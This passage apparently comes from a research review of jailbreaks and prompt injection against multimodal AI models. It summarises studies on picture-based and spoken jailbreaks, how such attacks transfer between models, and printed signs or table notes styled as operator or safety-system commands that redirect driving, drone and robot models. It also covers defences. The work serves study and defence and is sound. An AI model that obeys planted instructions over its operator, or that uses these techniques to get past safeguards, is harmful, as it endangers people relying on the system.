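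*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 models and tests 16 of them against eight kinds of deliberate picture-based attack that require no access to a model's internals. An attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful enough, does what the user asked and gives enough detail to be useful. By this stricter standard, attacks that wrote the request as text in a picture succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51.3% on GLM-4.1V.

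A more elaborate attack disguises the request so that the model has to decode it. It succeeded 50.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% on Gemma 3, but only 0.3% on DeepSeek-VL2, even though attacks using words in a picture succeeded 44.5% of the time on that model. DeepSeek-VL2's answers to the disguised requests averaged 1.19 out of 5 for doing what the user asked, so it probably failed to decode them. *Omni-SafetyBench* excludes this sort of accidental safety. As models get better at interpreting complicated inputs, some attacks that now fail could start to work.

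*OmniSafeBench-MM* can't show how much of the risk comes from pictures, because every attack includes one and there is no text-only version for comparison. Its disguised requests succeeded 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 15.3% on the newer GPT-5, but GPT-5 may resist all jailbreaks better, not just those with pictures.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

*Omni-SafetyBench* includes three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers rose, in percentage points, from single-modality to audio-visual requests.

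| Older model | Rise | Newer model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 4 | gemini-3-pro | 21 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 31 | gemini-3-flash | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15 | Qwen3-Omni | 13 |

The gap narrowed in two families and widened in the third, where the older model had almost none.

Recent open models look better in tests with pictures. Adding a blank picture had no clear effect on Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.8-27B, although in some settings they refused fewer harmless requests that sounded risky. Gemma-4-31B refused at least 98% of openly harmful requests with every kind of picture, compared with 94.5% for text alone. When text in the picture supplied the harm, it refused 99.5%. Requests with pictures of harmful scenes were still harder to handle, and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused only 50.8% of them.

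Commercial speech models also do well on plain requests. In *RedVox*, GPT-realtime-2 gave fully harmful answers only 1.1% of the time, and two Gemini 3.1 models did so 2.6% and 3.1% of the time. But another 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were harmless only because it misunderstood the request, so better speech understanding alone could make it less safe.

Developers' own documents are less helpful than they could be. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes of +0.10% in its automated text safety test and −0.33% in its image safety test, compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. These changes between versions don't show whether either version is less safe with images than with text. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers vision and disallowed content in separate sections. Separate scores reveal a gap between modalities only if the developer tests the same requests as both text and images.

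In the newer models tested, the gap has mostly closed for plain requests that are paired with an irrelevant picture or written inside one, but it remains for harmful scenes, audio-visual requests and spoken credentials. None of these refusal comparisons includes a GPT-6 model, so whether the most capable systems still have the gap is unknown.

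## Does a new modality bring new weaknesses or carry old ones?

Tests of plain requests don't show what happens when someone tries to jailbreak the model. An attack through sound or pictures could exploit a weakness that typed text can also exploit, so that a jailbreak written for the text box still works when a synthetic voice reads it out. Or the new input might have a weakness of its own, such as a response to faint noise that no typed sentence could imitate. Developers need to know which kind of weakness an attack uses, because fixing a shared weakness in text should also protect audio input, while a new one needs its own fix.

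The best evidence for old weaknesses comes from speech, and the best evidence for new ones comes from pictures.

### Written jailbreaks, read aloud

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, tested five omni-modal models, four of them open and the fifth a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that accepts audio. They used 100 harmful behaviours from a standard test set to compare three groups of attacks. The first group contained three published methods for jailbreaking models with typed text. The second contained the same jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The third contained four attacks that other researchers had designed for audio. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied with the harmful request.

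| Input | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, typed | 0.04 |
| Plain requests, spoken | 0.05 |
| Written jailbreaks, typed | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Written jailbreaks, spoken | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Attacks designed for audio | 0.23 to 0.62 |

The jailbreaks were somewhat less effective when spoken, but the best of them still worked better than anything designed for audio. They lost effectiveness more because the models gave worse answers than because they refused more often. Judging by stock refusal phrases, the models refused about 6% of spoken jailbreaks, compared with 1% to 3% of typed ones.

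An attacker who can both type and speak will use whichever works better. On all five models, the most harmful typed attack scored higher than the most harmful audio attack of either kind. The scores were 0.80 against 0.74 on GPT-4o and 0.94 against 0.69 on InteractiveOmni. Audio input therefore gave these attackers no stronger attack than typing did, although the scores don't measure the effort each attack took.

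An attacker who can reach the model only by voice is in a different position, and can use most of what others have learned about jailbreaking text. Chen and colleagues simulated this by selecting jailbreaks that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and playing them to the other four models, where they averaged between 0.48 and 0.71. Two of the attacks designed for audio use no typed text, and they averaged only 0.21 and 0.27 on the same four models, even though one of them had ten tries at each request. Selecting jailbreaks that had already succeeded somewhat favours them in this comparison, but the difference is still large.

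*AudioJailbreak* (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion nine months earlier, finding that text jailbreaks read aloud were ineffective against end-to-end speech models, which take in sound without transcribing it first. The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement. *AudioJailbreak* used Zou and colleagues' automated method from 2023, which tends to produce unpronounceable strings.

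The models had also improved. Averaged over the three methods, speaking a jailbreak instead of typing it reduced its effectiveness by 0.52 points on InteractiveOmni, but by only 0.12 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.08 on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues describe the last two as the most recent and capable models in their study. If that pattern holds, models that understand speech better will also be easier to jailbreak by voice.

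### A limit on how far speech and text can differ

Developers train omni-modal models so that the spoken and written versions of a sentence produce similar internal states. They call this "alignment" between modalities, which is different from training a model to refuse harmful requests. The "alignment curse" is that a close match between speech and text also lets jailbreaks transfer between them.

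Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let P(text) and P(audio) be the distributions of internal states that a set of prompts produces when typed and when spoken, and let U be any set of answers, such as all the harmful ones. The theorem compares the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the KL divergence of P(audio) from P(text) is at most δ, then

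| Pr(U, spoken) − Pr(U, typed) | ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof starts from the probability that each internal state leads to an answer in U, which is the same whether speech or text produced that state. The overall probability of an answer in U is an average of these values, all between 0 and 1, so switching between text and audio can't change it by more than the largest difference between the probabilities that P(text) and P(audio) assign to the same set of states. Pinsker's inequality limits this difference to at most √(δ/2). In a cascaded system that transcribes perfectly, δ is zero because the language model receives the same text either way.

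On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence for jailbreaks made with a method called PAP was 0.02, so the limit is

√(0.02/2) = 0.10

The harmfulness score fell from 0.84 for typed prompts to 0.75 for spoken ones, a gap of 0.09. For a second method, AutoDAN-Turbo, the divergence was 0.22, which limits the gap to 0.33, and the observed gap was 0.25. At a divergence of 2 or more, the theorem no longer constrains the gap, because the limit is at least 1 and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. The divergence estimates for the third method, ReNeLLM, and for everything on InteractiveOmni are that high.

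| Model | Method | Estimated divergence | Limit | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | None | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | None | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | None | 0.47 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | None | 0.48 |

Both gaps that the theorem covers are within their limits, but this is not a strict test, because the theorem concerns the probability of a harmful answer and the gaps are in a graded score. That mismatch is probably minor, since the same proof works for an average score between 0 and 1 if the score depends only on the answer. The estimates of δ are a bigger problem. The researchers compressed each internal state to 15 numbers before comparing speech with text, and compression can only hide differences.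 The true divergences may therefore be larger, and the true limits looser, than the table shows.

The theorem also sets only a maximum for the gap and doesn't predict its size. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the ReNeLLM jailbreaks had 15 times the divergence of the AutoDAN-Turbo ones but almost the same gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that ReNeLLM jailbreaks depend on punctuation and layout that are lost in speech. On InteractiveOmni, where all three divergences were above 3, the likelier explanation is that the model matches speech to text poorly.

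Refusals may carry over in the same way. If typed requests get a harmful answer with a probability of at most ε, the theorem implies that spoken versions get one with a probability of at most

ε + √(δ/2)

For example, the maximum is 0.14 when ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.02. The nearly equal scores for typed and spoken plain requests fit this, and so does the *VoxSafeBench* finding that models refuse openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. A developer who improves refusals in text may therefore get much of the same improvement in speech without extra training.

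This reassurance applies only to speech that has a written counterpart. An attacker can add carefully chosen noise to a recording and push the model's internal state far from the one the typed sentence would produce, so δ is no longer small.

### Pictures that worked on only one model

The altered pictures of 2023 had no written counterpart either, so they were a new kind of weakness. They would be most dangerous if an attacker could design one on an open model and use it on a closed one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether this is possible, using more than 40 open models that accept images.

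They first designed pictures against 30 of the models, one model at a time. Every picture jailbroke its target model for many different requests. None worked on any other model, regardless of whether the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had received safety training.

Attacking several models at once often helps an attack transfer to other models, so the team next designed pictures to jailbreak groups of eight. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group and took about as long to find as a picture for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

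Attacks transferred only between closely related models. In one experiment, four models had the same starting point and differed only in the additional training data that three of them received. A picture designed to attack the model without that data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was designed for. Further training also weakened the attack. A picture designed for a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of only about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% for the same model with no attack.

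The team had more success when it designed a picture against eight close relatives of a single target. Such pictures worked nearly as well on the target as on the models they were designed for, except on one model whose training had an extra first stage that updated only the connector between the image encoder and the language model.

An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of GPT-5.6. A company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the result secret is more exposed, just as the fine-tuned speech recognisers were more exposed to altered recordings.

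Schaeffer and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures. The first is that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom, because it can take vastly more forms than the 20 or so tokens that an automated text attack might choose. This freedom makes an altered picture easy to find, but it may also let the search find one that suits the quirks of one model, or of eight, and has no effect on another.

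The other possible reason is the connector, since the one related model that resisted had learned its connector differently. The researchers did not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, which they warned might give different results.

### Why text travels better

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) follows up the second explanation with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal state φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs a weighted sum of them, w · φ(x). A second network gives the same output for every input, but its internal states are a rotated version of the first network's.

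If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, because the networks agree on every input. Now suppose the attacker changes the internal state directly and chooses the change that most affects the first network. The second network receives that change at the wrong angle. The fraction of the effect that survives is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation, the average size of this fraction is about

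√(2/(πH))

If H is 4,096, a common size for language models, this is about 0.012. Only about 1% of the effect remains, and it is as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that typed jailbreaks transfer between models because every language model receives the same text. A picture acts more like a change to a model's internal state, because each model's connector turns pictures into vectors in its own way.

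Two of their experiments support this. In the first, they designed text jailbreaks against two image-accepting models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, whereas the pictures had almost never worked. In the second, they altered the connector's output vectors instead of the picture, and this attack transferred. Evidently the language models respond to such vectors in similar ways, but the connectors differ. Users of a hosted model can't exploit this because they can choose the picture but not the vectors.

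The argument's weak point is its comparison of an altered picture to a change inside the model. A picture is an input, so under the mathematical model an altered picture should transfer perfectly. In practice it doesn't, because real models respond differently to strange pictures, and the comparison mostly restates that fact. The connector experiment is better evidence, though it covers only models with a separate connector and may not apply to encoder-free models such as Gemma-4 12B. But Rando and colleagues also failed in 2024 to transfer image jailbreaks between models that process text and pictures in a single network.

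### Pictures that did transfer

In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues reported in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that a single image could jailbreak many models for many requests. They designed the image using only one open model and tested it on five others. On three sets of requests, the average share of harmful answers rose from 6% to 52%, from 41% to 71%, and from 35% to 59%.

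The picture caused only part of the increase because the researchers also changed the wording of the typed request. They measured the effect of the wording alone on four of the five models. On the first set of requests, the new wording raised the average from about 6% to 25%, and adding the picture raised it to 58%. On the second set, the new wording had no effect on average, so all the increase came from the picture.

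The same method was much less effective on commercial models. Adding the picture raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 32% across three small models and from 24% to 26% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 30% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute the results for the last two models to size, since they designed the picture on a far smaller model. Larger open models had also resisted the picture better than smaller ones from the same family.

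The successful picture contained patterns that looked like letters. Cui and colleagues think these helped it transfer between models because developers train most models that accept images to read text in them. If so, the pictures that transfer best rely less on one model's quirks and more on an ability the models share.

The strongest results so far are from October 2026. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed pictures on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on two other open models and two commercial ones.

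| Target | Altered pictures | Request written in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70% | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 20% |

These rates are far higher than Schaeffer and colleagues found for models that weren't closely related, but the attacker had an easier task and more help. Each picture in this table was designed for a single request, while the 2024 pictures had to work for every request. When Zhang and colleagues tried one picture on 40 new requests, it worked on 34 against the original model and on 22 against InternVL.

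The help came from two small classifiers trained on each target's responses to earlier jailbreak pictures. Removing one classifier lowered the success rate on InternVL from 70% to 55%, and removing the other lowered it to 39%. Training them requires many queries to the target, which a provider might notice. Schaeffer and colleagues designed their pictures without using any of the target's responses.

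The averages also depend on which requests count as harmful. They include requests for financial, legal and health advice, which Cui and colleagues left out of one of their test sets because it isn't clear that answering them does harm. On GPT-5.6, the altered pictures succeeded 60% of the time for financial advice and 21% for illegal activity.

Even the lower figure means the failure to transfer was temporary. It lasted about two years for pictures and four for altered speech recordings. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't try text jailbreaks on the two commercial models, so their results don't show whether attacking through the picture was easier than attacking through text.

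### Which kind of widening?

Sound also has weaknesses of its own, at least against attackers with full access to the model. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested two open speech models that gave no harmful answers to typed requests, clean speech or speech with random noise. Specially altered recordings jailbroke them 79% and 92% of the time.

This comparison is between an attack through sound and no attack through text. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) reports that altering only the typed text jailbroke Qwen2-Audio, one of the two models compared, 91% of the time. In the paper's tests, attacks on text alone were consistently stronger than attacks on sound alone. But on the four open models tested, attacking text and sound together succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacking either alone.

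A new modality could make a model easier to attack by carrying a message that could also be typed, by giving the attacker finer control over the model's internal state, or by letting the attacker split a request between inputs. For attackers who can't see inside the model, the evidence best supports the first of these. Speech mostly carries jailbreaks that already work as text, so it adds little for attackers who can type to the model but helps a great deal when they can only speak to it.

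It is well established that images give finer control to attackers who have full access to a model. The 2026 results suggest that images now give some of that control to attackers without full access, even against commercial models. Nobody has yet shown that this makes such a model easier to jailbreak than it already was. Showing that would require a comparison with the best text attack on the same model.

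Splitting a request between sound and text has the least support. Two of the audio attacks that Chen and colleagues tested combine sound with typed text, and both averaged 0.62, below all three text-only methods. The joint attack by Krishnan and colleagues beat text alone, but it altered both inputs without dividing the request between them, so it is further evidence that sound gives finer control, not that splitting a request helps.

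## What limits attacks that reach a multimodal model through a camera or microphone?

In nearly all the image and audio jailbreak experiments described so far, the attacker gave the model a file. A chatbot's user can do that, but an outsider attacking someone else's robot or phone has to put a signal where its camera or microphone will pick it up. Crossing a room or a street can distort that signal enough to make the attack fail.

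### What a room removes

An uploaded file arrives exactly as the attacker made it. The provider's software may then shrink or compress it, but usually in the same way each time. A camera or microphone, by contrast, records something slightly different on each attempt.

Distance removes detail. Suppose a camera has a view 60 degrees wide and takes pictures 1,000 pixels wide. At a distance of Z metres, each pixel covers about

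2 × Z × tan 30° / 1,000 metres ≈ 1.15 × Z millimetres

A letter 5 centimetres high then fills about 43 pixels at 1 metre and 4 pixels at 10 metres. A pattern with details 1 millimetre across is already too fine for the camera at 1 metre. Both have a maximum range, but the letter's is much longer. Seen from 45 degrees to the side, the letter keeps its height and 71% of its width. Dim light adds noise to the picture, which can hide a faint pattern at levels far too low to hide black letters on white paper.

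Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. If software merges blocks of 16 pixels into one, and an attacker has randomly raised or lowered each pixel by ε, the merged pixel typically changes by ε/√16, or a quarter as much. A pen stroke several pixels wide has nearly the same value throughout the block, so averaging hardly affects it. Compression formats such as JPEG and MP3 save space by discarding detail that people barely notice, and a faint alteration has to be made in that same detail to go unnoticed.

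Attacks that use sound are also affected by echo. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples later in a recording at 16 kHz. The microphone records the two added together, which changes the value of every sample. People can still understand the words, but an alteration that depends on exact sample values is no longer the one the attacker made.

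Ordinary speech loses little between a loudspeaker and a microphone. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which a loudspeaker played 100 sentences to a phone and a speech recogniser got only 7.45% of the words wrong. The error rate was 78.23% for sentences that the researchers had altered, so some alterations survive playback, though these only garbled the transcript.

### Signs that a driving model follows

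A camera can pick up a written instruction as reliably as any other lettering. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs could mislead models that control vehicles. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but had no access to its internals. Software chose each sign's wording and colours.

One of their targets was DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model questions about photographs from six cameras and turns the answers into an action. The photographs were real, but the researchers inserted the signs digitally. Two drone tests used simulated scenes. For the physical test, the researchers printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera while another vehicle blocked the car's path. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, such as saying to drive on when it should stop.

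| Test | How the sign reached the model | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | Simulated scene | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | Simulated scene | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | Added to real photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the other vehicle | Printed | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
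| Robot car, sign beside its path | Printed | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The first three rows are for images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. On the DriveLM photographs they had used, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 81.8% of the time. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes that as success "on driverless cars", but the test used photographs, not a moving car. InternVL, a smaller open model, often gave the attacker's answer without any sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points on DriveLM.

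Printing the signs did not noticeably weaken them. The physical test was easier in some ways because it took place in a university corridor and gave the model a simple choice. It included poor lighting, but the university lists heavy rain among the conditions still to be tested.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. In the landing test, GPT-4o followed 6.3% of signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, and 25.5% of plain signs with well-chosen words. It followed 72.8% of signs with both optimised colours and well-chosen words. In the police-car search, it followed 86.5% of the plain signs.

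Signs designed for a single landing image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but 48.4% on new ones, whereas signs designed for several images kept almost all their effect on new images. An attacker who doesn't know exactly what the camera will see therefore has to accept a somewhat weaker sign to get one that works more reliably.

In one of its explanations, GPT-4o identified the risk that the robot car could hit something if it moved forward, but treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe. In a simulated flight, where the view changed continuously, a sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof.

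The stickers that failed on most commercial cars had to disrupt detectors that the stickers' designers couldn't inspect. A sign with a written instruction relies instead on reading, which multimodal models do well. But Burbano and colleagues did not test a commercial car, so their results don't show that a sign could redirect one.

### Notes on a robot's table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, examined why vision-language models (VLMs) follow such text. They photographed a real worktable from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets on it, and asked a model to plan a robot arm's next move. The correct move was to put a fruit in the blue basket, but a printed note on the table suggested a different move.

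The study used 20 misleading notes and a control note that wished the reader a nice day, with three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command. The researchers ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for 5,670 trials, none of which moved the arm. They set the models' randomness to its minimum, so the ten repeats add little, and the study is closer to 567 separate tests.

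Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, and neither did the control. Notes written as if from an operator, a safety system or similar authority succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command, but at most 13% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command stated a rule, and then succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. A more explicit command therefore made the robot easier to mislead. The table's layout made little difference.

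The models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. But models often mentioned a note and still followed the operator.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeyed it, if mentioned | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| With a warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
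| With a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| With all text hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is the product of the first two (for GPT-4o, 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27). Qwen was safer because it mentioned the notes less often and usually rejected those it did mention. Gemini mentioned notes more often than GPT-4o but obeyed a smaller share of them.

The researchers identified mentions of a note by searching for keywords in a short explanation that the model gave after stating its plan. A model could have noticed a note without mentioning it, so the finding that noticing is nearly necessary depends on how faithfully these explanations describe what influenced the plan.

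The warning worked much better on Gemini than on GPT-4o, which still obeyed some notes every time when the command stated a rule. For the second check, the same model compared the plan with the original command in a separate conversation. Hiding the text stopped every attack because the model never saw it. None of the defences harmed performance on the control trials, but sorting fruit requires no reading. Hiding text could hinder a robot that handles medicines or parcels, because it needs to read labels.

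### Signs seen through smart glasses

People who wear smart glasses may also need a model to read signs and other text around them, particularly if they can't see well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested 12 models on six tasks, including judging whether the way ahead was safe and which way led to an exit. They started with 600 digital images, then printed misleading signs and took more than 200 photographs through smart glasses, mostly in controlled indoor settings.

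Distance weakened the physical attacks most. Averaged over the 12 models, the success rate fell from 27% at 1 metre to 13% at 2.5 metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero, and the rate for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, fell from 67% to 29%. Dim light reduced the average only from 22% to 20%, and viewing the sign at a 45-degree angle reduced it from 22% to 19%.

The table shows results for six of the models on bright photographs taken within 2 metres, before and after the researchers added a filter.

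| Model | Wrong about safety | With filter | Wrong about the exit | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69% | 12% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 54% | 8% |

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from about 26 photographs, and a single photograph changes the rate by about 4 percentage points. The differences between tasks are still large. Gemini 3 Flash never gave the wrong answer about safety but was wrong about the exit more than half the time, so testing only one task would be misleading.

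The filter finds text in the picture, uses a language model to estimate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones. This leaves most useful signs readable, but unlike hiding all text, it lets some attacks through. Li and colleagues also tried correcting the model's internal representation of the image. On the two open models they tested, this reduced wrong answers about the exit by the same amount as the filter.

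None of these three studies of signs tested GPT-5 or a later OpenAI model. The newer models resist prompt injection in text much better, but it is unknown whether that protects them against a sign on a wall.

### Sounds played across a room

An attacker with full access to an audio model can hijack it by altering audio in ways that listeners barely notice. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 models. These rates don't measure whether the alterations still work after being played through a speaker and picked up by a microphone.

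Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with full access to the model. Their sounds made it produce a chosen phrase every time when supplied as files, but none worked when a laptop played similar sounds to a phone. They then designed sounds to tolerate simulated distortions, and the best version succeeded in all ten of the model's responses.

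Playing those sounds through the air still made them easier to disrupt. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% stopped the attack completely, although the original file survived the same change. Compression with a neural network also stopped every re-recorded attack. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these defences could probably design sounds to withstand them.

*AudioJailbreak* reports playback tests on eight open models, again with full access. One loudspeaker played an innocent user's question, and another played the attack just afterwards. The attack was meant to make the model answer with a fixed, rude refusal. The average success rate was 78% at 1 metre, 60% at 2 metres and 37% at 3 metres. On Qwen-Audio, the attack failed completely unless its design allowed for echo.

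The same study compared earlier jailbreaks on Qwen-Audio. The success rate of one that relied on finely altered sound fell to 0% after playback, while one that used only spoken persuasion worked nearly as well as it had as a file. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) found that many voice jailbreak requests also succeeded when played at a distance of 1.5 metres, but models resisted a smaller group of requests more than they had before playback.

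Attackers without access to the target model succeed less often by slightly altering a recording than by generating a new sound. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) used public audio encoders to design sounds, then played them outdoors and in a car for Audio Flamingo 2 to identify. Slightly altered recordings produced the attacker's chosen label 1.25% to 11.8% of the time when a phone recorded them. Newly generated sounds, such as a new gunshot rather than an altered recording of one, did so 18% to 19% of the time. These tests measured recognition, so they don't show that the model would have obeyed a command.

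Spoken instructions require no such access. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played a second voice or disguised speech over a user's request and recorded which actions 11 models tried to take in a simulated environment. With digitally mixed sound, the models followed the attacker 49% of the time on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of Flash-Lite's resistance was probably poor comprehension, because it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

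Liu and colleagues also ran physical tests, in which attacks generally succeeded less often as distance increased. Foreign-language instructions remained comparatively effective because they depend on the model understanding the words. Inaudible commands lost more of their effect, although *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) found hardly any loss between 1 and 4 metres for a near-inaudible method.

One defence separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker, and blocks the request if the second voice seems to be giving a command. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 49% to 14%. The false alarm rate was 1.5% or less in a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. The defence is also less reliable if the attacker imitates or replays the user's voice.

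### Which physical limits remain

Distance still limits attacks through a camera or microphone. The camera has to resolve the letters and the microphone has to pick up the words, and in the glasses and loudspeaker tests, a few metres halved the success rate. An outsider also has to be near the device or leave something near it.

Attacks that rely on small changes to a sound or image are also still very hard to carry out in real rooms and streets, especially when the attacker can't inspect the model. Researchers with full access to the model have overcome much of this difficulty for sound at short range. That mostly puts devices running open models at risk, because attackers can get the same access to those models.

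Other limits disappear when the model can read and follow instructions. LiDAR spoofing required special equipment and precise aim, and attacks on older speech recognisers had to produce one exact transcript. A printed sign needs no special equipment, precise aim or exact wording, and the model's ability to read despite shadows, odd angles and unfamiliar lettering helps the attacker. The older attacks haven't gone away. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a study that fed false physical signals to the sensors of a model that controls robots, in simulation and on a real robot.

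People can see a readable sign, a weakness that an ultrasonic command lacks, but this helps only if someone nearby understands the sign and has time to act. Burbano and colleagues got DriveLM to follow signs in Chinese and Spanish as well as English, and someone who relies on smart glasses to read signs aloud can't check them.

Voice assistants could in principle accept commands only from members of the household. Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a public street can't be restricted to known people in this way, because it may have to follow a sign held up by a road worker it has never seen before. Ignoring all written instructions would make the car less safe, so it has to judge whether each one makes sense in the circumstances.

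## Can one input be used to check another?

A car could check a written instruction against its other sensors. If a sign reads "road clear" but the LiDAR detects a lorry ten metres ahead, the conflict is a reason to distrust the sign. Vehicle engineers have long relied on this redundancy. Several sensors measure the same object by different physical means, so a false signal sent to one should conflict with the others. A multimodal model also receives several inputs, but they don't always measure the same thing.

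### Blending readings and comparing them

*Sensor fusion* combines several readings into one estimate, even when they conflict. A *consistency check* compares readings and rejects one, or raises an alarm, if they differ by more than they should.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of fusion. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their lists of objects. If the camera's list contains a pedestrian and the LiDAR's doesn't, the conflict is easy to see. Most recent designs use feature-level fusion, which merges the sensors' data inside a neural network before the network identifies any objects. This is usually more accurate, but there may be no separate results to compare.

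To work out their own position, most automated vehicles use a Kalman filter. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found one in 14 of 18 recent robotics papers on fused positioning. The filter predicts where the vehicle should be from its measured movement, then corrects the prediction with each satellite or LiDAR reading. For a position along one line, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

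K = P / (P + R)

P is the squared uncertainty of the prediction, and R is the squared uncertainty of the reading. When the prediction has little uncertainty, P is small, so K is small and a single reading moves the estimate only a little.

Most such filters also include a consistency check. A common one treats a reading as an outlier if

(reading − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841

If the prediction and the reading are each uncertain by 10 centimetres, the filter rejects any reading more than about 28 centimetres from the prediction. If those uncertainties are accurate, it also rejects 5% of genuine readings. At ten readings a second, that is one false rejection every two seconds, which is acceptable if the filter ignores the reading but not if the car brakes each time.

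Other checks use facts about space, time and physics. A solid object blocks laser light, so a real car leaves an empty "shadow" behind it in a LiDAR scan. An object that appears to move 20 metres in a tenth of a second would be travelling at 720 km/h, so the reading is probably an error. And if a car's estimated position jumps sideways, its inertial sensors should have registered the movement. In their review of attacks on vehicles, Zhang and colleagues explain that such checks work because attackers find it hard to control an error precisely or sustain it. The checks are most effective outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

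### How well fusion resists an attack on one sensor

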